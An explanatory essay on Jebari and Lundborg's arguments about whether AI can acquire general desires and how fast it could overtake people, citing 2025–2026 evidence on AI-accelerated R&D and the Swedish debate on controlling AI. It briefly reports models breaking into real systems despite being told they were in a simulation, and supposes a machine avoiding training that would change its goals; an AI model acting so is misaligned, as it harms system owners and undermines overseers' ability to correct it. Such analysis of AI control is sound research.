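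The objection narrows Jebari and Lundborg's conclusion a great deal, even though they can fairly reply that people wrote the rule that scores a game of chess and that nothing in AlphaZero's training rewards anything else. In the journal version they equate the internal process they rule out with self-improvement, but an AI might well improve itself by designing new training for itself or its successor. If training counts as an outside influence, their argument puts no limit on the desires such training would create. It applies only to a machine that learns and reasons while the source of its desires stays fixed.

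A machine might avoid training that it expected to change its goals, since keeping its goals helps it achieve them. But it would first have to predict the effects of the training, which a machine that can only play chess could not do.

### Can a narrow desire produce a broader one?

Jebari and Lundborg support premise 3 with an example from chess. AlphaZero's desire for a winning position can produce a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not vice versa.

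Human ambitions seem to work differently. Someone who cares only about winning a chess title may come to want money for coaching, and the desire for money can direct behaviour in many more situations than the desire for the title can. Jebari and Lundborg could reply that a desire's productivity includes everything it can lead to, so the original ambition was at least as productive as the desire for money. That would make premise 3 true by definition. But then nobody could call a desire unproductive just because its object is narrow, without knowing what else it might lead an agent to want.

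Max Tegmark, a physicist, gives an example of this in his book *Life 3.0*. A computer controls a character in a maze and scores points when the character saves sheep. A wolf can kill the character, so the computer learns to avoid the wolf, and Tegmark concludes that it has acquired a goal of self-preservation. Jebari and Lundborg think the computer has only learned which sequence of left, right, up and down gets the most points. If it had learned self-preservation, it would avoid other predators in the maze too, and it doesn't. This is a good reply for that game, and it suggests a useful test, because it would be harder to argue that a program that avoided unfamiliar predators had only learned a sequence of moves.

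AlphaZero is a convenient example for Jebari and Lundborg partly because it can perceive and do so little. Its only contact with the world is receiving board positions and returning moves. They treat this restriction as part of what it wants, which is a winning position on a digital board under the rules of chess. But an observer couldn't easily tell a program that wants only this from one that wants to win by any means and has no other means available. The difference would show only once somebody connected the program to the outside world.

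Linda Linsefors, an AI safety researcher, raised the related objection that some machines have beliefs and desires about the real world, whereas AlphaZero's concern only a model. An automatic lawn mower might learn that sticks get in its way and come to want to remove the tree that drops them. Jebari and Lundborg reply that real machines have much simpler desires than this example suggests. A Roomba vacuum cleaner, for example, turns at a random angle when it bumps into something. They also see no fundamental difference between desires about a model and desires about the world, since both play the same part in producing action.

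*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which the AI company's models broke into real systems, although their instructions said they were in a simulation. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, which fits the view that the two kinds of desire work alike. The incidents also show that an aim meant for a simulation can do harm outside it.

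### General-purpose agents and AlphaZero's successors

Jebari and Lundborg also discuss whether an AI could become general through something like pain. They point out that an AI punished for losing at chess learns only about chess, and would need new programming to play Tetris. Animals learn from pain to avoid a wide range of things, so a machine that felt pain as animals do would be a very general agent. "But we are nowhere near any such machine", they write. Nobody knows whether a machine can feel pain, but the remark is out of date on general agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. These agents now help people write software and handle companies' customer service, among other uses.

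These agents fit the paper's thesis. They are general because people trained them on a great variety of material, and none of them started as a specialised program, such as a chess program, and became general by itself. Their behaviour also fits the idea of a productive desire. An agent that has learned to do what its user asks is a little like the hungry rabbit. If it believes that its user wants a refund, it forms a desire to obtain the refund. But Jebari and Lundborg also expected, following Robin Hanson, that developers were unlikely to build general agency into AI explicitly, and that expectation has failed.

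Some philosophers doubt that such systems have desires. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) finds good reasons to ascribe beliefs and desires to many AI systems, though it notes that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users or prompts, which counts against its having stable ones. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents can have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of theories. Jebari and Lundborg's test is whether ascribing a desire to a system predicts its behaviour. An agent that works steadily towards whatever task it receives passes this test much more clearly than a thermostat does.

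Language models are a harder case for Jebari and Lundborg. The reader who called the Iron Ore AI defence circular also mentioned one, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a text, which looks as narrow an aim as winning at chess. But people write most of that text, so the model may predict better if it learns to imitate agents with wide aims. Premise 2 still holds, because the text comes from outside the model. However, a developer who looked only at the training objective could easily take the model for a specialised system, which makes accidental emergence more plausible than Jebari and Lundborg suggest.

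The name AlphaZero can mean a trained player or the method used to train it. The trained players have stayed specialised. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. But they used almost the same training method and settings for all three games, and researchers have since applied the method, and the wider approach of learning by trial and error, well beyond board games.

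*Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) describes DeepMind's attempt to overcome AlphaZero's need to learn each game from scratch. DeepMind built XLand, a virtual world that generates games automatically, and trained agents there on 3.4 million different tasks. The agents then coped with games they had not seen in training, including hide and seek and capture the flag. They come much closer than Tegmark's sheep-saver to passing the test of unfamiliar predators, although DeepMind says it is hard to tell how much of their behaviour is intentional. The system adjusted its own tasks during training, but it became more general because people had built it to reward general ability.

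AlphaProof finds mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Google DeepMind (2024) describes it as a language model combined with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* that it tackles the hardest problems by generating millions of variants and learning from them. These variants are new tasks that AlphaProof sets itself, but they all serve its search for the original proof, as premise 3 would predict.

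David Silver, the first author of the AlphaZero paper, has left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind AlphaZero. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that investors valued the company at $5 billion in April 2026. In this kind of training, people choose what the system is rewarded for, and Silver's company has no reason to limit those rewards to chess.

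## How fast AI would overtake people, and the Swedish debate about controlling it

Companies now build general agents on purpose, so it matters a good deal how long people will have to bring them under control. Jebari and Lundborg argued in 2018 that people would probably have a long time, because machines would have to overtake them in what they can do with technology, which varies much more from person to person than intelligence does.

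### Intelligence and techne

In the abstract of *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg summarise the argument, which has four steps:

1. Human intelligence has changed little over history, but human techne, the ability to solve problems with the help of technology, has grown considerably.
2. Techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does.
3. So if machines came to surpass people in techne, the transition would probably be prolonged rather than explosive.
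4. Human organisations could therefore control AI, and people should work on ways of controlling it.

Step 1 is a reason to measure machines by their techne. A Babylonian astronomer may have been as clever as any astronomer today, but could not have found a planet orbiting another star without a telescope, a computer and several centuries of physics. If tools account for most of what people have gained since then, a machine with a better mind but no tools might achieve fairly little.

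But the slow growth of human techne is weaker evidence about machines than it seems. It was slow because people had to invent everything for the first time, which latecomers don't have to do. A language model learns from much of what people have written about how to do things, and it can run the same software they do. It can't get a factory, a bank account or a regulator's trust from text, so step 1 is most convincing about these.

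Step 2 matters because of a well-known argument for a fast transition. Bostrom, following the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, points out that the village idiot and Einstein, whom people imagine as far apart, are close together on a scale of intelligence that also includes mice and possible machines. A machine that improved steadily might therefore pass both in a short time. But people may differ much more widely in techne. A farmer with a hoe and the head of a drug company have much the same kind of brain, but only the head of the drug company can bring a new medicine to millions of people.

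The first of two difficulties with this is measurement. Intelligence tests rank people against each other, so a score of 140 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 70, and techne has no agreed unit. Techne plausibly varies more than intelligence, but nobody can measure how much more.

The other, more serious difficulty is that most of the gap between the farmer and the executive comes from their positions. The executive has staff, money and laboratories, and the farmer would gain much of the same power as soon as he took over the job. A machine could cross the gap in the same way if a company gave it a budget and told employees to follow its instructions. So even if the range of human techne is very wide, a machine might not have to cross it gradually.

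### From a wide range to a slow crossing

Suppose that machines do have to cross it gradually. How long this takes depends on the width of the range and on how fast the machines improve. If the most capable people have R times the techne of the least capable, and machine techne doubles every D months, then

crossing time = D × log₂ R.

As an illustration, let R be 1,000. The machines then need about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That takes ten years at one doubling a year, or ten months at one a month. The table gives the results for other assumptions.

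| Time per doubling | Tenfold range | Thousandfold range | Millionfold range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 7 months | 1.9 years | 5.8 years | 11.6 years |
| 3.5 months | 1 year | 2.9 years | 5.8 years |
| 1 month | 3.3 months | 10 months | 20 months |

The time is proportional to the doubling time and to the logarithm of the range, so widening the range from a thousandfold to a millionfold only doubles it. Even enormous variation in step 2 therefore can't establish step 3 without some evidence about speed.

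The middle rows use real figures, though for a different quantity. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the figures, reports that this length doubled every seven months on METR's old estimate and about every 3.5 months for more recent models. A thousandfold increase would take a model from one-minute tasks to tasks of about 17 hours. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so they cover only part of techne.

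Improvement may also speed up. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, ten doublings take about 4.5 years. The first five take 3.4 years and the last five only 1.1. People would then have the least time to react as the machines approached the level of the most capable humans.

AI progress can speed up without leading to runaway growth, in which infinitely many generations of AI arrive within a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study that Forethought published in August, shows that such runaway growth is harder to get than recent economic models suggest. Growth can also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at any date, a possibility that has been neglected. Much depends on the generation time, which is how long it takes one generation of AI to help build a better one.

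Suppose each generation takes three months, and that the first doubles the machines' techne, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight and the fourth by sixteen. After a year their techne has grown by a factor of 2 × 4 × 8 × 16 = 1,024, which crosses the whole thousandfold range even though the growth is always finite. Jebari and Lundborg therefore need to show that the crossing would be slow compared with the time organisations take to act, not just that there would be no mathematical singularity.

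### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The most detailed evidence about a single company is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) recounts that a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on its models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI.

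The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. The ten-year crossing in the table would take five years at double the earlier pace, about nine years at 1.1 times, and about three and a half at 2.9 times. None of these is an explosion. A single doubling of the pace is compatible with what Jebari and Lundborg expected, but continued doubling is not.

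METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the findings as a sign that AI could be fully improving itself within a year, but he calls this a naive extrapolation and says bottlenecks could appear.

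Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research and development, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October. It also found that AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved. In an interview the following month, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, as covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

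These two statements are easier to reconcile than they look. "Recursive self-improvement" here covers any AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which it can do without making the whole process much faster. Imagine that AI could take over three quarters of the work and do it ten times as fast, while people did the remaining quarter at the old speed. The total time would fall to

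0.25 + 0.75/10 = 0.325

of what it was, so research would go about three times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, research would go only four times as fast. The part that people still do sets the limit.

Coming up with new ideas may be such a part. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI agents could discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The human technique trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15 per cent of its improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computer time. The result is early and covers only one technique, but the experiment tests original research more directly than a benchmark with known answers.

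The evidence suggests that there has been no sudden leap so far, but it also weighs against much confidence in a slow transition. AI is speeding up work at at least one leading company. Whether the speed-up continues depends on bottlenecks in ideas, experiments and computing power, and the variation in techne among people has little bearing on these.

### Which organisations would be in control

Techne makes the feedback loops easier to tell apart. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, which Forethought published in March 2025, distinguishes the loops by how much of the physical world they involve. AI could improve only its own software, or it could also design better computer chips or help expand the whole industry that produces them.

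A software explosion would need hardly any new tools, since a better algorithm can run on existing chips. Slow construction and scarce equipment would therefore do little to hold it back. An explosion across the whole industry would need mines, power stations and chip factories, which take years to build. The techne argument is much stronger for an industry-wide explosion, but the software explosion could come first.

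The type of explosion also affects who would have power. A software explosion would probably begin in the United States and concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms. If it extended to chip technology, countries in the supply chain such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that power. An explosion that drew on all of industry might heavily involve China and the Gulf states, and would spread power more widely.

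Human organisations could therefore control AI in a way that few people would welcome. One company might control its systems perfectly well and use them to dominate everybody else. To be protected from this, the public also needs somebody to control the company, which is harder if only the company knows how fast AI is progressing. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking at Anthropic's public models could still think the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from a single jump. The acceleration became clear only when the unreleased models were included.

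A warning threshold is one way to deal with this, but the people applying it may disagree about whether AI has reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR needed private data to reach this view, so the kind of outside control Jebari and Lundborg hoped for depends on access that a company can refuse.

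The definition of techne is more favourable to people, because AI is a tool and adds to its users' techne as long as it does what they want. Machines would then have to surpass people who use AI. People supervising an advanced system could also check its work with slightly older systems, but this helps only while they understand enough to notice when the checking has failed.

### Jebari's later work

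Jebari has since written about what happens to people's abilities and rights when they rely on AI. *The Future of Work*, which he wrote with the political theorist Markus Furendal, starts from two scenarios that are common in discussions of automation, one in which machines replace workers and one in which machines make them more productive. Jebari and Furendal divide the second scenario into augmentation, which gives workers more opportunity to develop skills and contribute to something worthwhile, and stunting, which gives them less.

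A warehouse worker with a headset that dictates every movement, for example, may pack more parcels but learn nothing from it. In the terms of the 2018 paper, the worker has more techne when using the headset, but less than before when working without it. The same could happen to people who supervise AI. An organisation might become more productive every year while its staff lose the ability to tell whether the system is making mistakes.

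In *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy*, Jebari and the political scientists Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg discuss a related problem for public authorities. Authorities increasingly use machine learning to support their decisions, and most of the academic discussion has been about efficiency and accuracy. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, they think this overlooks whether such decisions are democratically legitimate. On the theory they consider, officials must decide for reasons that serve the aims of the democratic lawmaker, and the public must have access to those reasons. A statistical model might correctly predict who will commit benefit fraud without providing a reason that anyone could examine or dispute. How much this matters depends on how the authority uses the model and whether other institutions ensure that citizens still get an explanation.

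Both papers are about AI that does what its operators intend. They show that workers or citizens can still end up worse off when an organisation successfully controls its AI, a possibility that the argument about existential risk tends to omit.

Jebari is continuing this work in a project led by Eva Erman, a political scientist at Stockholm University. On his institute page, *Karim Jebari*, he lists its subjects as the future of work, automated decisions in the public sector and implicit assumptions in discussions of artificial superintelligence. The last is also the theme of his papers with Lundborg. He is also working on a book for general readers about the links between climate change and security, and on a board game meant to teach policymakers about recent research.

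His 2025 survey of the "hinge of history", written with Roussos, Sandberg and others, deals with the long-term future more generally. The hinge is a period in which what people do will have unprecedented and perhaps irreversible consequences for civilisation. The phrase comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that humanity was living through such a period. Someone who believes that the hinge is now has a reason to spend money on reducing risks immediately, while someone who expects it in a century might do better to save.

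Jebari and his co-authors assess six definitions from philosophers, futurists and activists, and propose a new one based on decision theory. Their criteria include whether a definition makes human agency central and whether it helps anyone decide what to do. A definition that meets the first criterion would exclude a century in which an asteroid that nobody could deflect hit the Earth. The impact would be hugely important for the future, but no choice that people made in that century would matter much. The second criterion is also a good test for claims about AI, because telling a government that this decade is decisive gives it little guidance unless it also knows which of its decisions could change the outcome.

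### The Swedish debate

Several leading participants in the international debate about AI risk come from Sweden, including Bostrom and Tegmark. Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, is one of the most worried participants in the debate within Sweden, and he wants to curb the development of AI. Anders Sandberg urges decision-makers to plan for radical change, which could include great benefits as well as catastrophes.

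Jebari's paper on the intelligence explosion appeared in the same issue of *Foresight* as a paper by Häggström, and both address Bostrom's argument. Häggström's paper, *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examines the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, on which Bostrom bases his view of the goals a superintelligent machine would have. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued for instrumental convergence before Bostrom.

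Häggström considers a challenge from moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. If a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover these truths and feel bound to follow them, its intelligence would affect its goals. Häggström finds that this and other criticisms raise real doubts about how far the two claims hold, but are far from conclusive. He recommends some humility about predictions that rest on the claims.

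Häggström questions the part of the argument about what a superintelligent machine would want, while Jebari and Lundborg question the part about how quickly machines would overtake people. Somebody could accept both papers' conclusions and think that the danger is real, uncertain and likely to develop slowly enough for people to respond.

Sandberg has worked with Jebari more closely. Besides the hinge survey, they wrote *Ecocentrism and Biosphere Life Extension* (2022), about the view that ecosystems matter for their own sake. Some who hold it would welcome the collapse of industrial civilisation. Jebari and Sandberg reply that the ageing Sun will eventually destroy the biosphere, and that a technological civilisation might be able to postpone this. Jebari's work therefore treats advanced technology as a protection against existential risk as well as a source of it.

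People who want to curb AI and people who would rather concentrate on controlling it disagree partly about how long the transition will take, and the two policies can support each other. In the illustration above, rules that lengthened the doubling time from six months to a year would lengthen the transition from five years to ten, giving organisations the time that Jebari and Lundborg expected them to have anyway. Anyone who thinks that forecast was too optimistic therefore has a reason to want curbs. But curbs would also need human organisations that can find out what the companies are building and stop them. Sweden has no company among the leading developers and isn't on Forethought's list of countries in the chip supply chain, so it would have to do much of this through the European Union and other international bodies.
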